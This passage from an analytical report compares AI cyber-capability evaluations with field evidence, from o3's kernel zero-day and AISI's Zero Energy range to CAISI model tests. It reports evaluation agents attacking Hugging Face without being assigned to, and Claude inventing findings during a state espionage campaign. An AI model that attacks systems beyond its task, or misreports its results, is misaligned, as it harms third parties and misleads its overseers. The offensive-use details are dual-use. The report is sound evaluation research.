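OpenAI also ran o3 on two small cyber ranges. It failed both, even with hints, and succeeded only when the evaluators supplied part of the solution as code. They ran 30 trials in each configuration on the larger range. Even if all 30 trials fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 10%, and at that rate an attacker would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 tries. OpenAI repeated its warning that the results were probably lower bounds and included it in the cyber section, which the o1 card had not done.

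In its own tests, the testing company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. According to the card, the company concluded that o3 would provide "only limited assistance to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator". On its own website, Irregular stated the conclusion more broadly, without the limit to moderately skilled users, writing that o3 and o4-mini "do not pose a significant risk as a cyber-offensive tool".

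About a month later, the security researcher Sean Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, reported a zero-day in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that serves files over a network. It was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Heelan had found a different use-after-free while checking ksmbd by hand, and he used that one to test the models. He first gave them the code that handles one type of request, then gave o3 the code for all request types.

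| Model | Code supplied | Runs | Runs that found the known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 3,300 lines | 100 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 3,300 lines | 100 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | about 3,300 lines | 100 | 0 |
| o3 | about 12,000 lines | 100 | 1 |

In the first experiment, o3 found the bug in eight of 100 runs, reported no bug 66 times and produced 28 false positives. These counts add up to 102, perhaps because a few runs reported more than one flaw, though Heelan does not explain it. He describes o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, which found the bug in three of 100 runs, but that difference could easily be chance.

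o3 reported the zero-day in the larger experiment. Heelan does not state how many runs reported it, but Willison (2025) puts the figure at one in 100, which fits Heelan's estimate of about one real report for every 50 false ones. The kernel fixes linked in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-37899*, the public record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, confirm that the flaw is real. o3's reports also showed Heelan that his proposed fix for the bug he had found himself was inadequate.

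These rates help explain how a test can miss such an ability. At an 8% success rate, o3 would find a flaw at least once in 12 attempts about 63% of the time. At 1%, the chance drops to about 11%. If OpenAI had put the same 12,000 lines in its test suite and allowed the usual 12 attempts, o3 would probably have failed.

Heelan used no scaffold or tools, only a prompt that he sent to the model many times. His own expertise replaced much of what a scaffold would do. He picked the code, told o3 which type of flaw to look for, explained how ksmbd works and how an attacker could reach it, and recognised a real bug among the false ones in the output. He had not measured whether his instructions helped, and he compared writing them to saying a prayer.

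OpenAI's rating is *not contradicted*, because the High level requires automation, and in this case an expert directed the search and o3 produced no working exploit. Irregular's website claim is *weakened*, because a model that can find an unknown flaw in a network-facing part of Linux is useful to a skilled attacker, even though o3 missed it in 99 of 100 runs. The narrower wording in OpenAI's card is weakened less, because a moderately skilled operator might not be able to tell the one real report from the 50 false ones.

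### Two live intrusions

Unlike zero-day research, which happens on the researcher's own computer, an espionage operation has no permission and faces people defending the target. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented operation that used a commercial AI model. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

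Outsiders cannot compare the campaign with an earlier rating because Anthropic names only Claude Code, its programming tool, and not the model. In the post announcing the report, Anthropic said more generally that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and that it had recently argued that models had become useful to both attackers and defenders.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude mapped the victims' networks, found and exploited weaknesses, used stolen credentials to move between systems, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

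Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time is at least 86% in both examples, but time is a crude measure of human contribution. People chose the targets and decided when to start exploiting a system, when to use stolen credentials and what to take. They also built the scaffold, which connected Claude mostly to ordinary open-source security tools. Its custom parts joined those tools together.

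Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check every result, which slowed them down. Anthropic regards these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The verdict is *not contradicted*, but only because there is no rating of an identified model to contradict. The campaign is more useful for testing general claims. It fits well with Google DeepMind's conclusion that AI mainly gives attackers speed and scale, because the group relied on common tools and Anthropic saw little advanced exploit development. It fits less well with Irregular's view that models depend on humans to plan in messy environments. Humans kept the important decisions, but Claude worked through long sequences of steps inside real corporate networks with little supervision.

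The campaign also bears on whether a developer can correct a mistaken release. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It could do this only because the model ran on its own servers, and even so, several intrusions had succeeded before it acted. Anthropic is the main source for these events. It did not publish the victims' names or the evidence behind its 80% to 90% estimate, and it recommends AI defences of the sort its own products can provide.

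In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigators found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The intrusion adds evidence that large groups of agents can attack a real company without being assigned to, which scores on assigned tasks do not measure. It does not contradict a claim by OpenAI that its models were weak hackers, because the company had begun treating models as High in cyber five months earlier.

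### Claude Opus 4.6 and the OpenNDS flaws

Anthropic had itself reported zero-days found with Claude Opus 4.6, so the model was known to be able to find flaws. Its measured weakness was in exploiting them, as its low ExploitGym score showed. In tests on Chrome's V8 engine, Cheng and colleagues found that every model could trigger the known flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards controlling the engine's memory. Only Mythos Preview reliably went on to escape V8's internal sandbox.

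In April 2026, the security company Forescout reported four zero-days in OpenNDS, a widely deployed network program. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), Forescout's researchers found them using single prompts, an open-source scaffold for security work called RAPTOR, and their own extensions. One flaw was in code the researchers had already analysed by hand without noticing it.

Forescout's article does not identify the model that found the OpenNDS flaws, so the finds cannot be firmly attributed to Opus 4.6. Forescout tested 50 commercial, open-source and underground models and named Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 as the most capable, able to find and exploit vulnerabilities without complex prompts. It is also unclear how much RAPTOR and Forescout's extensions contributed, because the article gives no results for the models without them.

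In Forescout's 2025 tests, 55% of models failed basic vulnerability research and 93% failed exploit development. In 2026, every model completed the research tasks and half could build working exploits autonomously. The two rounds tested different models, so the improvement does not show that the earlier tests underestimated the older models.

The verdict on Opus 4.6 is *not contradicted*. Even if Opus 4.6 found all four flaws, Anthropic had already claimed that it could find such flaws. Forescout's statement that Opus 4.6 could exploit vulnerabilities with simple prompts seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' later description of February's best models as barely able to develop exploits. The most likely explanation is that the targets differed in difficulty. Cheng and colleagues used V8, the Linux kernel and heavily fuzzed open-source projects, which are among the hardest software to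 break. An attacker can do more with the same model against less scrutinised programs, so a low score on hard targets can understate how useful the model is to attackers.

### AISLE and the small open models

The security firm AISLE used field evidence to argue the reverse, that people were overrating one model and underrating the rest. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it showcased several old flaws that the model had found by itself. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities with whichever models suit the task, so it has an interest in showing that the model matters less than the system.

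The small models had modest records, and OpenAI's extra elicitation had barely helped gpt-oss. Fort gave eight models the FreeBSD function containing the best-known flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and asked each to assess the function's security in a single call. All eight found the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which costs $0.11 per million tokens.

The second flaw Fort tried, a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, was much harder. Only gpt-oss-120b recovered the full chain of reasoning. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, classified the code as robust. Fort also tried more than 25 models on a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't, and many expensive ones failed where gpt-oss-20b succeeded. He concluded that no single model is best at security work and that ability does not rise smoothly with size or price.

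Critics objected that Fort had picked out the relevant code for the models. Mythos Preview had started from whole projects. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the models received detailed context about where to look and what kind of bug to find. Fort's prompt did tell them that the function handled network data, and it identified the value an attacker could control. In the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a commenter contrasted searching a haystack for a needle with telling a needle from a single straw.

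A second objection came from a reader, Chase Brower, who gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function and found that it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. The models flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18. He published these results as an update and agreed that the test was fair.

Given these results, a warning by itself is nearly useless. Kaur's reasoning about failed tests also applies to successes. The models flagged the flawed code in 18 of 18 runs but also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18, so a warning multiplies the odds that the code is flawed by only 1.5. If one function in 1,000 had a serious flaw, a warning would raise the probability from 0.1% to 0.15%. The models may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code, because repaired code is unusually hard to tell apart from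 the flawed original. gpt-oss-120b made no mistakes, but with only three runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63%.

Within weeks, AISLE had tried the search without selecting the code in advance. In *System Over Model*, Fort described a simple scanner that sends every file in a project to a cheap model, asks for possible flaws, and has the model review its own findings over several rounds. He first tested it on the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. Both experiments included the same three open models.

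| Model | Flaw found, function alone | False alarms on repaired function | Flaw found, file scan | False alarms on repaired file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The scanner cut false alarms from 4 of 9 to 1 of 9, but detections also fell from 9 of 9 to 6 of 9. The false alarm figures for the file scan count only mistaken reports of the known flaw. Scanning a whole project produces many other false alarms.

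Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review, and AISLE's team examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked with stronger coding assistants. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the FreeBSD security team was still investigating a 26-year-old memory flaw when Fort published. All of AISLE's work that weekend, including the benchmarks and a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model fees.

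That answers part of the objection about isolated code, since a cheap model found unknown bugs without being told which file to read. But that model was gpt-5.4-nano, a closed OpenAI model, and Fort tested the open models only on files he already knew contained a flaw. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent blogger, clearbluejar, ran the scanner with gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B on about 50 FreeBSD files. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first. A second run found it, but the real report was hard to pick out among the false positives. The blogger then improved the results by changing the system around the models.

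AISLE's results do not contradict the small models' records, because none of the earlier tests had ruled out that such models could recognise a flaw in a function they were shown. Nor do the results weaken Anthropic's concern about Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, since Fort wrote that his experiments did not show open models finding a flaw and weaponising it on their own. They do weaken the idea that finding such bugs requires a restricted frontier model. An evaluator who tests a small model with one plain prompt will miss what the model can find as part of a cheap scanner with a good review stage.

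### What field reports leave out

Researchers seldom publish failed searches. Suppose 500 people each try a model on some program, and each has a 0.5% chance of finding a zero-day (invented figures). There is a 92% chance that at least one of them will succeed, and readers will hear about that success. Heelan, unusually, counted his failures. Google did not report how many runs Big Sleep made, and Infosecurity Magazine reported Forescout's four finds without giving the number of programs or attempts.

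Controlled tests can measure how many vulnerabilities models miss. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) had six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, attack five web applications containing 118 known vulnerabilities, without access to the source code. The models found 4% to 8% of the vulnerabilities on their own and 10% to 19% with standard web-testing tools. When the models judged source code instead, they wrongly flagged 10% to 50% of the safe functions as vulnerable.

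The same paper also reports more than 100 zero-days in public code repositories. Both results can be true, since an AI system can find many flaws overall and still miss most of those in any given program. The controlled scores are probably underestimates as well. Dahiya and colleagues built a structured testing method into agents to make them specialists, and those agents found more than half of the flaws in each family. The researchers favour specialised models, but their results also suggest that general models would do better with the same method.

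Experts also choose the targets. Project Zero picked a database it considered promising, and Heelan chose code he had already been studying. This makes the model's task easier than an open search, though the results still matter for security because skilled attackers choose their targets carefully too. Because experts pick the targets, most field reports measure what a model adds to an expert and provide little evidence about novices. Checking the results also takes expertise. If a false report takes half an hour to dismiss, Heelan's ratio of one real flaw to 50 false reports means about 25 hours of expert work per real flaw, and paying for that work may cost far more than running the model.

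Finally, a single find does not meet a threshold that requires reliable automation. Some attackers care more about an exploit's reliability than its existence. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, so buyers value stability. At the Infosecurity Europe conference in 2026, Michael Price of the security company VulnCheck said that models could not yet exploit vulnerabilities reliably at scale, but he expected them to become really good over two to four years (Infosecurity Magazine, *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*, 2026). In the same article, David Brumley, one of ExploitBench's creators, warned against extending its Chrome results to other targets, such as web applications. The warning applies equally to a find in OpenNDS or SQLite.

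An attacker can find flaws more reliably by repeating runs, though. At a 1% success rate, 300 runs would find a flaw about 95% of the time if the runs are independent. The attacker then has to pick out the real report from hundreds of false ones. Heelan did this by reading the reports, because o3 could not run the code. Big Sleep could run the code it examined, so a crash could confirm that a flaw was real without an expert's judgement. Testing o3 with hundreds of runs and a debugger would have been much closer to the automation described in OpenAI's High threshold than giving it 12 attempts at a CTF task was.

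## Government threat assessments and model evaluations

Governments have to plan for attackers who have a debugger and can run a model hundreds of times, including future attackers using models that haven't been released yet. Their agencies therefore publish forecasts as well as test results. Results from newer models can count against a forecast, whereas a claim that a model lacks some ability can be refuted only by results from that same model.

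### What the NCSC forecast

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, bases its assessments on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic research and public sources. Its 2024 and 2025 forecasts cite no model tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a low score on a particular test influenced them.

The NCSC states its judgments using a scale shared by British intelligence analysts, in which each term stands for a range of probabilities. From least to most probable, the terms in these forecasts are "remote chance", "unlikely", "realistic possibility", "likely", "highly likely" and "almost certainly". Some events that the agency calls unlikely will probably happen even if its judgments are sound, so one such event doesn't show that it judged badly, though a run of them would.

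In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* judged that AI would "almost certainly" make cyber attacks more numerous and more damaging by early 2026. The agency expected attackers to improve their existing techniques, and thought more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. It also assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, and advised keeping that assumption under review.

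The NCSC's incident counts can't show whether AI increased the volume and impact of cyber attacks. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, quotes the agency's 2025 review, which classed 204 of 429 incidents as nationally significant. For the year to August 2026, ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 80 of the 337 incidents that needed the agency's support were nationally significant. If the two reviews counted incidents the same way, the total fell by about a fifth and the number of nationally significant incidents by about three-fifths. But the forecast compared a world with AI to one without it, and the counts don't show what would have happened without AI.

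In 2024, the NCSC seems to have underestimated how much AI would help attackers with lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network. It expected even highly capable states to get only "minimal uplift" over the next two years. In September 2025, Claude was using stolen credentials to move between victims' systems for a state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught. The group could presumably have done this by hand, so it gained speed and saved labour. Whether that amounts to more than minimal uplift depends on how the NCSC would measure it.

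In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI would make skilled attackers better at finding and using zero-days. It considered "the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027" and expected that skilled people would still have to be involved. It added that technical surprise was likely.

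An attack counts against this forecast only if it fits every word of the description. "Fully automated" excludes operations in which a person approves the important steps, and "end-to-end" excludes those in which the model starts inside the network. The NCSC doesn't define "advanced", but in the same assessment it expected only highly capable states to harness AI fully in advanced operations. OpenAI's Critical level is comparable, since one way for a model to reach it is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The deadline is also ambiguous, because "to 2027" could mean until the start or the end of that year.

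The known cases of hostile use up to December 2026 fall short of the description. In the espionage campaign, people chose the targets and decided when to exploit a system, and the group relied mostly on common tools. The Hugging Face intrusion was closer to full automation, because nobody had assigned the agents to attack the company, but it grew out of an OpenAI evaluation, not a hostile operation. As of July 2026, the NCSC had not yet detected attacks by fully autonomous AI systems, according to Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*.

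Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The article also describes a major AI-fuelled attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. It gives no counts of the reported attacks and doesn't explain how much of the attack on the department people directed. The NCSC had already predicted AI-assisted attacks with near certainty. Evidence on full automation comes mainly from AISI's tests.

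### Two estimates of the doubling time

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time had been 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models emerged. Anyone planning defences two years ahead would expect the horizon to grow 8-fold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second.

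AISI called this revision an acceleration, but the estimate could also have changed because the data improved. If both estimates cover a period starting in November 2024, the horizon would have doubled 1.5 times by November 2025 at 8 months per doubling, and 3.2 times by February 2026 at 4.7 months per doubling. The best models would have had to make up the difference of 1.7 doublings in three months, or one doubling every seven or eight weeks. That is possible but very fast. It's more likely that the November estimate was already too slow, either because AISI had few models to fit or because the estimate included earlier years of slower progress. AISI notes that its historical estimates rest on even fewer models than the recent ones.

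The token budget doesn't explain the revision, because AISI kept its 2.5-million-token cap. The trend is steeper at 50 million tokens, so the cap makes progress look slower than it is.

Errors in the human timings could have the opposite effect. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. If those estimates were all wrong by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, but it would if only the estimates for long tasks were wrong. Suppose tasks rated at two hours really take one hour, while the 16-minute ratings are correct. An apparent rise from 16 minutes to two hours would then be 1.9 doublings instead of 2.9, and a measured doubling time of 4.7 months would really be 7.2 months.

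Two checks make an error of that size less likely. AISI recalculated the February trend with each model left out in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model produced the result. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks over the same period. METR uses its own tasks and human timings, so a mistake in AISI's timings would not affect its results. The first check is weaker because every version of the fit uses the same timings.

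Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Even under the cap, they succeeded so often on AISI's longest tasks that the results showed they were above the trend but not how far above. AISI also has few measurements of how long its longest tasks take humans. In May 2026, AISI wrote that it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Most of the revision from 8 to 4.7 months therefore looks like a late correction to an estimate that was too slow. The jump that followed looks like real progress, but the suite was too easy to measure its size.

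ITPro is less cautious than AISI was in May. It cites the two doubling times as background to a warning by Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, and adds that the strongest models since February "are improving even faster". Leaving out caveats can exaggerate a threat as well as understate it.

### From Mythos Preview to Zero Energy

In its first report on Mythos Preview, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had gained access. On the test range The Last Ones, the model averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the range had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alerts, so AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

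A statement of that kind rules nothing out, so a later result can't contradict it. AISI was equally careful about Mythos Preview's failure to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial ones.

In May, AISI reported that a later version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, up from 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. If both versions had the same underlying success rate of about 45%, ten attempts each would produce a gap of at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before. AISI concluded that later versions of one model can change AISI's estimates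 of what frontier models can do. A system card based on an earlier version, such as OpenAI's for o1, is therefore a poor guide to the released model.

On 1 December, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that detects malicious activity on individual machines. AISI planted no route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that NCSC specialists reviewed the design and found no complete route.

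Each model started with access to the network but no login credentials. AISI told it to obtain an administrator credential for the research section and gave it no hints.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

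AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI's chief executive as expecting it to hold "for a lot longer". AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout the year, but progress still outran them, according to CursDeGuvernare's Romanian report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The government testers knew the current models well but underestimated the next ones, so the error did not come from a weak test.

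GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the token cap AISI used for its published doubling times. Even a cap of 50 million would probably have stopped about half of the model's runs before they succeeded.

Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate above about 78% in that set-up. In every run, though, a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems immediately, so they began, in AISI's words, "from a position of assumped compromise". The runs are therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on a corrected version. AISI plans to fix the router and test models from both outside and inside the network.

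Other conditions made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere. Nobody monitored the network or responded to incidents, AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring ability but means the result doesn't show how the public versions would behave.

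AISI calls its results a minimum. It believes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve them, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. "Minimum" is accurate for Zero Energy as AISI built it, but it would be misleading for a guarded company network, where the models might do worse.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier evaluation, found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The AISI result doesn't contradict this, because Irregular was describing its own tests and Zero Energy was not fully hardened. The two evaluations show how much a test's difficulty matters. On Irregular's short network attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. The models would seem nearly equal from those scores alone, but on Zero Energy Sol failed every time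 and Astra succeeded in every completed run.

Irregular also found almost no difference in evasion, the ability to avoid detection, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%. Zero Energy had no security team to evade, so it provides no evidence that the Astra models have become less weak in this area.

### The forecast after Zero Energy

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded the same day in the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports his warning that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports his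 view that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

That view conflicts with the NCSC's judgment of May 2025 that skilled attackers would need to remain in the loop, unless breaking into a poorly protected company doesn't count as an advanced attack. Whether the forecast has failed depends on whether "development" meant that hostile actors would carry out such attacks or that such attacks would become possible. The public record to December 2026 supports the NCSC on the first reading, but Zero Energy weakens the forecast considerably on the second. The Astra models worked for hours without help and devised new techniques against a hardened network, but they fell short of "end-to-end" because of where they started.

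Zero Energy makes OpenAI's precautionary Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra look justified, since the model later did most of what the definition of Critical describes. It doesn't fully confirm the rating, because the target was a simulation with some of its protection switched off.

Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which would include the NCSC's own forecast of May 2025. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) extends the agency's outlook to 2028. The agency now thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. Using AI in malware requires much less than full automation, so that forecast can come true without showing whether the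 May 2025 forecast was right.

Haigh's practical advice hardly depends on which reading is right. He urged organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, patch the remaining exposed ones within hours and monitor them continuously. He acknowledged that none of this was new. Organisations that decided in 2025 that this work was too expensive, because they assumed attackers would need skilled staff for every intrusion, have the most reason to reconsider.

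### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Governments also test models after their release. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart of AISI. On 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and concluded that the model lagged the frontier by about 8 months.

The cyber part of the evaluation used 285 difficult CTF tasks from a training platform at Arizona State University. The models ran in a generic agent built on ReAct, the same think-then-act method that Palisade used, with a budget of 1 million weighted tokens per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32%, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. The 32% is an estimate, because CAISI ran the model on only some of the tasks and inferred the rest statistically.

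The 8 months is not a cyber figure. CAISI combined results from cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, with equal weight for each. It used a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted all the abilities and difficulties together and expressed ability as a score, where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds. V4 Pro's overall performance was similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier.

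DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. A critic could argue that CAISI got a lower result because its testing was too weak. CAISI used a generic agent that wasn't adapted to DeepSeek's model, and its budget was small compared with AISI's long runs. CAISI weights its tokens, so its 1 million can't be compared directly with AISI's 2.5 million, but AISI calls even its own limit relatively low. CAISI acknowledges that it tends to report lower scores on SWE-bench Verified than other evaluators do, probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets.

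CAISI has good answers to part of this criticism. It chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked those on which DeepSeek did badly, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. Some of CAISI's tests are private, so models are less likely to have seen the answers. CAISI also gave every model the same scaffold and budget. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, to check that the model was running properly.

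None of these answers shows that 32% is close to the model's limit. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so matching DeepSeek's score on it doesn't show whether the agent suited the model on long hacking tasks. Choosing the benchmarks in advance prevents biased selection but doesn't add any elicitation on them.

Giving every model the same token budget can rank them fairly and still understate what each can do. As an invented example, suppose each doubling of the budget adds 4 percentage points to every model's capture-the-flag (CTF) score. Raising the budget from 1 million to 32 million tokens, which is five doublings, would then add 20 points.

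| Model | Score at 1 million | Score at 32 million (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 91% |

The three models keep the same order and the same gaps at both budgets. But if a government had set a danger threshold at 50%, only GPT-5.5 would cross it at the smaller budget, and all three would cross it at the larger one. CAISI's comparison supports the claim that DeepSeek V4 Pro is weaker than Opus 4.6 much better than it supports the claim that DeepSeek V4 Pro can't do a particular task.

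The ranking is fair only if the models gain about equally from extra effort. If V4 Pro gained 7 points per doubling and Opus 4.6 gained 4, V4 Pro would lead by 67% to 66% at 32 million tokens. AISI still matched each open model with the same closed ones at 50 million tokens, which suggests that such reversals are uncommon when only the budget changes. Changing the scaffold poses a greater risk to the ranking. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same in Meta's format, but their scores separated under Naptime.

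The same number of tokens can also cost different amounts on different models. CAISI compared V4 Pro's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, which also scored 32% on the CTF tasks. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. An attacker with a fixed sum could therefore often give V4 Pro a larger token budget than a comparable American model.

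Readers may also find CAISI's "8 months behind" figure more reassuring than they should. It puts V4 Pro at about the level of the best models of August 2025, and in mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the tactical work. The figure covers general ability, and the model used in that campaign may have been better at hacking than V4 Pro is. Still, a lag behind the frontier is a poor measure of safety when the best models of that time were already useful to spies.

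### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, covers another Chinese open-weight model. Z.ai had published the weights on 16 June, so CAISI's findings could inform the public and policymakers but not the release decision. Z.ai had reported no cyber results of its own.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It rated the model as comparable to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. That put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in cybersecurity. A general estimate like the one for DeepSeek V4 Pro can therefore overstate the gap in cybersecurity.

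The table gives the scores behind this comparison. The CTF scores for Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from the May evaluation.

| Model | Hard CTF tasks | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% (estimated) | – |

GPT-5.5 leads on CTF tasks and Mythos Preview leads on ExploitBench, so which model looks more dangerous depends on the test. CAISI scored models on ExploitBench by the share of possible steps towards a full exploit that they achieved. It also turned on a feature that prompts a model to continue when it stops early. Both choices should make CAISI less likely to underestimate a model's ability than if it had used an all-or-nothing score and let the model give up.

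CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, on the mathematics benchmarks, and the model's scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI's report describes no such prompt for the cyber tests. Nobody knows whether one would have helped there, but Z.ai had little reason to look for one.

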